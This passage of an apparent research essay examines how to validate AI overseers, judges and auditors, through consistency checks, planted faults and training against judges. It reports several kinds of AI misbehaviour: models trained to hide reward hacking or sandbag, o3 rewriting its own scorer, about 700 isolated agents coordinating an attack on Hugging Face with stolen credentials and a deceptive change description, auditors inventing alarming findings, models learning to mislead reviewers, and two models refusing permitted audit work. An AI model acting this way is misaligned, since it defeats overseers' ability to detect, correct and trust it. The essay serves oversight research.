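The conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), tracked accuracy best. Violations correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation check, which requires P(A) and P(not A) to sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that handled negation more consistently tended to be less accurate on the news questions. The conditional check may be more useful partly because it catches a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent, which the negation check passes perfectly. Such a forecaster gives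 P(A and B) as 0.5, when its other two answers imply 0.25.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy exists partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A consistency score may therefore help to compare overseers that have not been tuned to improve it, but it would be a poor training target.

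*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces checks for models that compare answers. Each judge compared every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The researchers then calculated the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit some ranking, with ties allowed. If the answers have a true ranking, the judge made at least that many mistakes. On the harder set, where one model wrote all six answers, the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed an average of 4.1 changes per question, so at least 14 per cent of its verdicts were wrong. GPT-5 Chat needed 6.7, or 22 per cent. On questions with known answers, ranking 13 judges by this number gave nearly the same order as ranking them by real error rates (a correlation of 0.88).

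The lower limit holds only if there is a true ranking, which a fuzzy task may not have. The judges in the study seem to have changed their criteria from one pair to the next. When a model first wrote a rubric for the question and used it for every pair, it reversed its preferences 16 per cent less often after a swap. This is probably an improvement, but a judge would also become more consistent by sticking to a mistaken rubric.

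### The same content in other words

If a paraphrase preserves the meaning but changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, it switched to predicting a violation in half of the cases where it had predicted none. They checked the paraphrases by hand but concede that some may have changed the meaning. This risk would be greater with a long proof, where a seemingly harmless change of notation can introduce an error.

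An overseer can pass a consistency test while barely examining the work, since one that approves everything always gives the same verdict. Repeating the same question is an even weaker test. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of the answers the same score all three times, yet their scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. Stronger judges would do better, but the study shows that repeatability is poor evidence of accuracy.

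### Worse flaws and worse verdicts

Developers can also make a piece of work worse on purpose. In the legal experiments by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then was given versions of each suspect's criminal record that were plainly better or worse. In 78 cases (5 per cent), it refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. These decisions can't all be right, and we can tell that without knowing who deserved bail.

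To apply this to a safety assessment, someone could make one copy that removes the control group from the main experiment and a second that also omits a failed test. The second copy has every flaw of the first plus another, so people can agree that it is worse even if they disagree about how serious each flaw is or how good the original was. Proofs are harder to compare this way because one fatal error already makes a proof invalid. A second fatal error should not make a judge more confident in the proof, but it need not make the judge less confident either.

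A judge that gives a higher score to the version with the inserted flaw has either missed the flaw or weighed it wrongly. If its scores fall as they should, the judge can recognise the flaws that people thought to insert, but it may still miss a capable model's own errors, which may be subtler or of a kind nobody has imagined. Experiments on models with known hidden traits extend this approach.

### More time and more skill

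As overseers get closer to the truth, they should also agree with one another more. Some evidence suggests that extra effort at least reduces contradictions. When Fluri and colleagues let the chess engine Leela search eight times as many possibilities per position, the number of inconsistent evaluations fell to a third or less of its earlier level, and in some cases to less than a sixth. Feng and colleagues similarly found that a model judged more consistently at higher reasoning settings.

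If verdicts keep changing as judges read more, developers should not rely on the early ones. The judges may need more time, or the question may have no settled answer. Convergence is harder to interpret, and probably the weakest evidence of the four, because verdicts could converge without becoming more accurate. Extra research made people more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers, and more capable models make mistakes that are more alike.

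### Labels from coherence alone

These checks look for mistakes in verdicts that an overseer has already given. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used coherence to produce the verdicts. Their algorithm begins with a few random labels, such as "true" or "false", then adds and revises labels in search of a set with a high value of

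α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same mathematics problem, both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

A model trained on these labels was 77.0 per cent accurate at judging solutions to mathematics problems, compared with 78.1 per cent for one trained on correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. The researchers also used a task on which models easily beat people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 80 per cent, the same as training on correct labels, while people managed 60 per cent. Wen and colleagues were so suspicious of these surprisingly good results that they reran the experiments with the correct labels deleted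 from the files.

Wen and colleagues then invented a task on which they expected the method to fail. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, and nothing given to the model indicated this. The method did no better than guessing. Coherence evidently leads to a concept the model already associates with the task, which may not be the concept people have in mind. They therefore still want people to check that a model interprets its instructions as intended.

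According to the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind work when the model's expectations before the task are a good approximation to the process that produced the data. This is plausible for school mathematics, which is common in the training text. It is much less clear that the condition holds when the question is whether next year's model is deceptive, and nobody can check without answers to that question.

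### Why a coherent falsehood passes

The poem experiment shows that coherence can miss the intended concept. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already proved something stronger about an earlier method. That method trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations, using each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If the classifier gives these versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, training minimises

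(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of the probabilities is 0, which stops the classifier from assigning 50 per cent to everything.

A classifier can rely on any property that some questions have and others lack, such as containing an even number of letters. It sets p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 when a question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the formula are then zero for every question, so a classifier that counts letters scores as well as one that detects the truth. Training might still find the truth-detecting classifier first, but the formula doesn't favor it.

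When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, this method and two similar ones did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The classifiers had often learned to detect the added word. When the text instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, they learned to detect Alice's opinion.

A judge can satisfy all four predictions and still be wrong. Suppose a judge in 1880 answers every question about light by consulting textbooks. The judge gives the aether a 99 per cent chance of existing and a 1 per cent chance of not existing, which adds up to 100 per cent as it should. Rewording the question doesn't change the answer. A paper with one error by textbook standards gets a low mark, and a paper with two gets a lower one. More reading makes the judge surer and brings other well-read judges to the same view.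 The tests compare verdicts only with one another, or with changes that people already understand, so a judge with a complete and consistent picture of a world without relativity passes them all.

Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability partly to deal with this problem, since a random property should be hard to predict from other examples. But a false standard can be very predictable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods, including a variant of Wen and colleagues' algorithm that uses less compute. When the task was to judge whether public statements were accurate, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to labels for political value judgements,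 which have no correct answer, as to labels for mathematics.

Some of these datasets are artificial, and Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model. They worry most, though, about the use of such methods where people have no labels. Every score the developers can see may look good there, so nobody would notice the failure until it did serious damage.

### Choosing a thermometer without a standard

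Self-consistency has nevertheless helped scientists choose an instrument when they had no standard to check it against. Early physicists needed a substance that expanded with temperature in a known way to make a reliable thermometer, but they needed a reliable thermometer to learn how a substance expands. Their choice of substance affected the readings. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, according to *Inventing Temperature* (2004) by the philosopher Hasok Chang.

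In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault narrowed the choice of thermometer without assuming that any substance expands evenly. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with one another, because a single situation can't have several temperatures. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), which follows Chang's account, reports that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other, so Regnault preferred air.

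Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than competing thermometers, but not that they were correct. Confirmation came from a temperature scale that William Thomson defined using thermodynamics. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by Thomson and James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice.

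Developers could copy Regnault by running a debate about the same proof with different debaters, prompts and judges. If the verdicts vary widely, the method is unreliable, whether or not the proof is correct. If they agree, the method could still have a fault that all the versions share. Regnault faced this problem in the 1840s, because all his air thermometers contained air and comparing them might not have revealed a fault in how air expands. Judges trained on the same text could likewise share errors, and there is not yet an independent theory to check them against, as thermodynamics later provided for thermometers. Regnault also assumed that each situation has a single correct reading, which may not be true of a fuzzy task.

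### What a rich network can test

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how traits are related, so they can test whether a new measure reproduces those relationships as well as whether it agrees with itself. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, a language model that estimates 109 psychological attributes from a person's writing or questionnaire answers. For 150 pairs of attributes, such as depression and anxiety, the researchers compared the correlation between Chiron's estimates with the published one. The two sets of correlations matched well, correlating at about 0.81. Chiron's estimates for all 109 attributes also rose or fell as they should when the researchers varied the strength of the evidence.

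Chiron's estimates for individual people were much less impressive. They correlated with people's questionnaire scores at 0.39 on average, a little above the 0.32 to 0.35 of leading general-purpose models. Self-reports are imperfect, so this figure probably understates Chiron's accuracy. But a model can match the correlations between attributes in the literature without estimating individuals accurately. If someone assigned each person's complete set of estimates to a stranger, every correlation between attributes would stay the same, so the shuffled scores would match the literature as well as before. However, their agreement with individual self-reports would fall to about zero.

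This is another coherent falsehood, and it passes 150 tests at once. Some of the match may also come from Chiron's training, which included synthetic questionnaires covering all 109 attributes. Still, a model that confused depression with introversion, or gave socially desirable answers for everyone, would be unlikely to reproduce so many published correlations.

Nobody could list 150 established relations for oversight. The few candidates include Elasky and colleagues' condition that the critic be more accurate than the judge, and Khan and colleagues' finding that more skilful debaters make judges more accurate. Researchers needed answer keys to discover both, and a new generation of models could change either. To build a network of such relations, researchers would have to measure how verdicts vary with factors such as debaters' skill, argument length and the capability gap, then learn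 which relations hold across generations of models.

### Must correctness cause the verdict?

In 2004 the psychometricians Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that even the richest network is not enough, because the attribute must also exist and cause the scores. In a line Freiesleben quotes, they wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". In the shuffled version of Chiron, for example, a person's anxiety no longer influences their anxiety score. Borsboom and his colleagues also doubted that a network could determine what is being measured, because few psychological terms can be defined just by their relations to other terms.

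Freiesleben replies that researchers can't yet meet the causal account's requirements. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and researchers who study models' internal mechanisms have mostly found ones for narrow things, such as a particular landmark or arithmetical operation. Refusing to talk about abilities until they find more would be too strict, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. Freiesleben attributes the difficulty of pinning down meanings to the sparse networks that psychologists have had to work with, and expects richer ones for models, which are easier to test. If an attribute does cause the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so checking for them is at least a necessary step.

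Much of this defence does not carry over to oversight. Freiesleben's main worry about the causal account is whether the attribute exists, but on a crisp task it plainly does, since the Hilbert proof is either valid or invalid. That leaves the objection to the causal requirement, and here Borsboom and colleagues seem to be right. An overseer is useful only if it would have given a different verdict had the proof been faulty. A judge can pass every coherence check without meeting this condition, as the textbook judge of 1880 did. Running many tests on the same overseer does not help much either if they all compare its verdicts with each other.

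The causal account is also easier to apply to an overseer than to a person's intelligence. Psychologists can't raise someone's intelligence to see whether their test score rises, but developers can put an error into a proof and see whether the judge objects. Developers can test the causal claim directly only for mistakes that people can recognise and insert, and they have to infer from those results whether it holds for mistakes beyond human understanding.

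Fuzzy tasks are harder for both accounts. If experts disagree about what makes an experiment relevant to a future model, there may be no single attribute called relevance, and Borsboom and colleagues would then say that a judge's scores have nothing to measure. Freiesleben's approach at least lets the experts spell out their networks, as Cronbach and Meehl advised, for example by predicting whether a safety technique that works in the experiment will also work on the next model. But a network that fits the data primarily justifies a way of talking about models. Before releasing a model because a judge approved it, a company would also need reason to think that the judge would have objected if the model had been dangerous.

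## What can be learned from failures planted on purpose?

Researchers can test whether a judge would object to a dangerous model by building a model with a known fault and seeing how the judge responds. Because they planted the fault, they can check the judge's verdict on it even if nobody can check anything else about the model.

Planted failures can also test auditors of research. One study found that a language model told to like owls can pass this preference on to another model through lists of numbers that never mention owls. Researchers wrote a sabotaged version of the study's code that uses different animals and a tenth of the training data. These changes make the effect disappear. An auditor gets the paper with either the honest or the sabotaged code and estimates the probability of sabotage. The researchers can score that estimate without deciding how good the original study was.

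Psychologists call a similar check known-groups validation. If two groups are known to differ in some attribute, a test of that attribute should separate them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes to the church. Its makers checked it by comparing church members with people who did not go to church. Churchgoing is only a rough sign of attitude, since some people go out of habit, but equal scores for the two groups would have been a strong reason to doubt the scale.

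Churchgoers may also differ from other people in age or respect for tradition, and a questionnaire that measured either could separate the groups just as well. An experimenter who plants a flaw can avoid this problem by keeping everything else the same. Psychologists who test anxious patients have a different advantage, since they did not cause the anxiety.

### Models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. In another game that year, teams had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not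 enough to identify them.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. Researchers can't narrow this range by asking the same teams to try again, because the teams now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

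The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of training models not to confess it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. Many then confessed when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do, so the researchers trained them to stop. For half of the models, they used only examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour. For the others, they also penalised confessions, which made the models harder to catch.

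The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A tool that altered the model's internal activations to make it more honest lowered success to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent spent time on these.

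The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success almost as much as the tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the same 14 behaviours, the same agent succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. The best tool overall reached 86.6 per cent on the easier models, but on the harder ones no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the researchers had built only the easier models, they might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

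Which set-up worked better also depended on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When the agent could also read conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41.

### Why auditors also need innocent models

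Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. An agent that had seen the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and include the correct one 71 per cent of the time without talking to the model. Haiku had not seen the list, but the example shows why known-groups validation needs both models with hidden behaviours and models without them.

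In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to be a better auditor. They planted behaviours in the instructions the target model reads before a conversation. When they rewarded the auditor for concerning findings, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they used a pass-or-fail reward on the planted behaviours, it learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

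They had more success when a judge compared two audits of the same model and rewarded the better one, but they still had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare. With these models making up half of the training, the auditor's final score for avoiding false positives was 99.6. Its score for audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. The auditor also improved on AuditBench, where the behaviours are planted through training instead of instructions. This is evidence that the skill carries over from one way of planting faults to another, but going from planted faults to natural ones is a bigger step.

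### Overseers with known flaws

Experimenters can also plant flaws in the overseer. In one experiment, a language model learned to play a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to as many of six good words as possible. The partner is a fixed program that picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it reaches any of four bad words, so the researchers can calculate the true score of any clue.

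Short programs with deliberate flaws simulated human overseers. A lazy overseer ignored two of the good words, and a negligent one ignored two of the bad words. A biased overseer considered all the words but halved the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words.

The researchers tried three ways of using each overseer. In direct scoring, the overseer estimated the clue's score unaided. In consultancy, the model listed the words it was aiming at, and the overseer decided whether the partner would pick them all. In critique, a second model named bad words it expected the partner to pick too early, and the overseer checked these objections. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

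| Overseer | Direct scoring | Consultancy | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Lazy | 49% | 100% | 91% |
| Negligent | 43% | 71% | 91% |
| Biased | 41% | 71% | 72% |

Consultancy makes up for laziness because the overseer no longer has to search through the good words. Critique also makes up for negligence because the critic searches through the bad ones. Critique reaches only 91 per cent because the critic sometimes misses the right objection. Neither method removes bias, because the overseer still has to compare two words and gets the comparison wrong.

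The researchers then gave the model an extra reward for fooling the overseer. When the negligent overseer scored directly, the average true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73 words, while the overseer's estimate fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.00. With critique, the same overseer was still right 91 per cent of the time.

The rules of the game determine which method repairs which flaw, so the experiment is more useful as a model for other studies than as evidence about people. Researchers who follow it have to say how a method compensates for a particular weakness, and then ask whether it would do so in real use. They also need to know which weaknesses the real overseers have. Someone reading a long safety assessment may be lazy, negligent and biased at once. Bias is the main concern on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and neither method repaired it.

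### An investigation that relied on AI readers

In real audits, nobody has a list of the faults to be found. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board. Some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how three outside researchers tried to work out what had happened.

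The researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to notice such errors, and they expect they missed others.

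Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement. One agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

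GPT-5.6 Sol had also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in the analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

For a few questions, the researchers had something to check their answers against. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the researchers used these to test their method for reconstructing the times of all the others. They also traced 100 randomly chosen messages to see whether the transcripts included the agents that had sent them. For the agents' motives and deceptions, they relied on spot checks, which were difficult because short extracts made little sense out of context. The errors they happened to catch don't show how often errors occurred.

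Planted cases could have helped here. For example, the researchers could have mixed in 20 transcripts to which they had added a deception and 20 with harmless alterations. They could then have counted how many of the deceptions the analysis agents reported and how often the agents raised a false alarm.

### How often do AI auditors miss misbehaviour?

METR's doubts led Hall and Thompson to test AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). The transcripts came from MALT, a collection that METR published in 2025. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's original tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work.

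At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 rewriting the function that measured its performance so that it always passed. We can't infer from these figures how many errors remain in METR's report, because deciding whether one transcript contains reward hacking is much simpler than piecing together the actions of hundreds of agents over several days.

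Even with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, most flags can also be false alarms when sandbagging is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, an auditor that catches 80 per cent will flag 80 of them. It will also flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in seven flagged transcripts will contain sandbagging, and the auditor will miss 20 that do.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where people must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The standard estimate is

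prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In this example the auditor flags 5.75 per cent of the transcripts, so the estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. But if none of the transcripts contained sandbagging and the false-positive rate on them were 5.75 per cent, the auditor would flag just as many and the estimate would still be 1 per cent. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore more reliable for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour, where a small error in the false-positive rate can account for the whole estimate.

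### Training on answers that come from running code

Transcripts are expensive to label because people have to read them. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an AI overseer on questions that a computer can answer. The overseer would first learn from a large collection of experiments on the model it would oversee. It would then practise harder oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally learn to answer questions asked in ordinary language.

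Each question becomes a short Python program. A program that looks for sandbagging, for example, gives a model a set of tasks twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the skill of the replies from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports sandbagging. The overseer learns to predict some of a program's outputs, such as which kinds of task produce a large drop, from its other outputs. Developers can get the right answer to any such question by running the program, so Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be "wrong".

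That is true of what the program measures, but a drop of 1.5 points may not be sandbagging. A model might reply more cautiously when it sees the label, and the rater might mistake caution for lack of skill. Or the model might recognise tests from subtler clues and underperform with or without the label, so the program would find no drop. In Messick's terms, the first problem is construct-irrelevant variance and the second is construct underrepresentation.

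Steinhardt wants people to be able to inspect and run the code behind each answer. This would at least give experts who disagree about sandbagging a precise definition to argue over. The plan is at an early stage. Transluce's *Research* page lists a report from 6 November 2026 on predicting the effects of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning is a natural place to start, because researchers who fine-tune a model can measure what changed.

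### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to all of these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in kind. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection about their own models, each of which they trained narrowly to have a single behaviour. Earlier work found that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely and be harder to detect.

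Some planted faults may instead be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were specially trained to resist confessing, whereas o3 wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would judge every submission correct. Hall and Thompson's auditors also did better on reward hacking than on sandbagging, most of which researchers had planted by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instructions from its reasoning. But these are different behaviours, so the comparison doesn't show that natural faults are easier to find.

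A detection rate on planted faults puts no limit on how many natural faults an auditor misses without some assumption about how similar the two kinds are. Suppose experimenters plant 50 faults in a large body of code, and the auditor finds 40 of them, along with 12 faults that nobody planted. If the natural faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the auditor has found 80 per cent of them too, so there were 12/0.8 = 15 in total and three remain. But the auditor would report the same results if it had found only one natural fault in ten, in which case there were 120 and 108 remain.

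If an auditor found all 50 planted faults, the experimenters could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of faults like those. It could still miss every fault of another kind, and planting more faults like the first 50 wouldn't show whether it does.

A weaker assumption can be enough for some purposes. If planted faults are at least as easy to find as natural ones, the detection rate on planted faults is an upper bound on the rate for natural faults, and a low rate is good reason not to trust the auditor. If planted faults are at least as hard to find, the rate is a lower bound, which a developer needs to justify relying on the auditor. Each assumption needs its own evidence.

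One reply to the objection is to plant faults in many different ways. If an auditor does about equally well on all of them, it is less likely to depend on traces left by one technique. So far, results have varied a great deal between techniques. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Davies, 2026) likewise found that a monitor's miss rate depended heavily on how researchers produced the dangerous transcripts, and concludes that a separate argument is needed to apply such a rate to real use.

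Researchers can also compare planted faults with natural ones that come to light later. AISI tested a monitor for cheating by AI models on examples that people had found by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss other cases. Such comparisons are probably the best direct evidence available of how similar planted faults are to natural ones, but they cover only natural faults that someone found, and an auditor and a human reviewer may both overlook the subtle ones.

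METR faced this problem when it looked for signs that agents had tampered with their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked actions, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. Tampering that left no traces would not have shown up. METR considers such tampering unlikely, because agents capable of it would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. The argument is sensible, but it depends on skilful tampering being preceded by clumsier attempts in the same records.

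Reporting misses by type makes the remaining assumption smaller and easier to examine. Suppose an auditor finds 90 per cent of planted faults of certain types, and developers have reason to think that 70 per cent of natural faults are of those types and as easy to find as the planted ones. The auditor then finds between 63 per cent (0.7 × 0.9) and 93 per cent of all natural faults, depending on how many of the rest it finds. A single overall detection rate would not allow this calculation. However, developers cannot estimate the 70 per cent from the planted faults, and for failures that no deployed model has yet shown, they have no natural cases to estimate it from.

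## What happens when the overseen system adapts to the evidence?

Most of the tests described so far assume that measuring a system leaves it unchanged. AI systems can break this assumption in two ways. When developers train a model on an overseer's verdicts, training reinforces whatever the overseer rates highly, whether or not it is correct. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Psychologists have long dealt with a human version of this problem in hiring.

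### Faking on personality tests

Job applicants have a reason to describe themselves as more conscientious than they are. *Testing personality in student selection* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which the same people took personality tests with and without something at stake. On average, they scored moderately higher when the result mattered.

Faking on personality tests changes how job applicants rank, because some exaggerate more than others. According to *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026), it also inflates the correlations between scales. The wish to look good raises a person's scores on all of them, so a researcher looking for convergent evidence could mistake the inflated correlations for a sign that the scales are valid.

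Many tests include validity scales to catch this. The items typically ask about common failings, such as ever having told a lie, and someone who denies them all is probably trying to make a good impression. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring Be Identified Through Different Traces Under Faking?* (2023) lists traces of faking, including high scores on these scales, unusual patterns of answers, and a difference between someone's scores on two occasions.

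A high score on a validity scale suggests faking but doesn't prove it, since an unusually scrupulous person would get one too. Comparing scores from two occasions is more direct, but employers rarely have a score from a time when the applicant had nothing to gain. Warning applicants against faking can reduce it by 50 per cent at most, according to Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*.

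Researchers disagree about whether faking makes the tests worse at predicting job performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (2021) says it does, while Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, start from a meta-analytic finding that it does not. They suggest that working out what the ideal applicant would answer takes cognitive ability. If so, a faked score could still predict performance because cognitive ability helps people do well on both the test and the job, even though the score no longer measures conscientiousness. This might not matter to an employer, but it should matter to a developer testing an AI system for honesty, because the most capable dishonest systems would get the best scores.

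### Training against a judge

Unlike applicants, who choose to fake, a model can come to mislead its overseer without intending to. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes an evolutionary way this can happen. If developers retrain or remove models whenever they detect misconduct, the misconduct that remains is the kind they don't detect.

An early experiment with human reviewers showed that training can make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and another to write programs. Both learned from automatic rewards that approximated human approval. Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training, taking up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

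After training, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one of the two rewards used for the stories. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points.

Reviewers misjudged 31.3 per cent of programs written before training and 45.7 per cent of those written after it. If a developer had measured the reviewers' reliability before training, the figure would have been accurate then but would no longer have applied once training had finished. Every accuracy figure for an overseer has this limit, because it describes how well the overseer judges a particular model at a particular stage.

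The models were small and the reviewers were hurried, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The study also gives a reason to be cautious about testing with planted failures. A detector that read models' internal activations had been almost perfect at finding deception that researchers had planted, but did no better than chance on these unintentionally misleading programs.

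### Does a better judge last longer?

If a judge becomes less reliable as a model trains against it, developers need to know what determines how long it stays reliable. It could be the judge's own ability, or how much more capable it is than the model. If reliability depends on that gap, a judge that works well today could fail on a more capable model.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. There were 12 pairings of model and judge. Let F₀ be the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts before training and F the share it accepts later. The fooled fraction is

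(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

One judge accepted 26.5 per cent of wrong answers at first and 86 per cent late in training. Its fooled fraction was therefore (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81.

Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates, but accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than four points. The short training partly explains the lack of larger gains, since even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model improved by only 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no detectable gain.

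One planned comparison counts against the idea that a judge's lead over a model determines how quickly the model learns to fool it. By Wang's measure, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, so its fooled fraction should have taken at least as long to reach one half. It took about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

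Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were also less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14). But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, for either the speed or the depth of the hacking. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and the exception solved the problems about as well as its model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overseers that are clearly weaker than the systems they oversee.

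### Debate under training pressure

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on weaker judges. They trained a stronger Gemini model to solve competition mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. Neither version used the correct answers for training.

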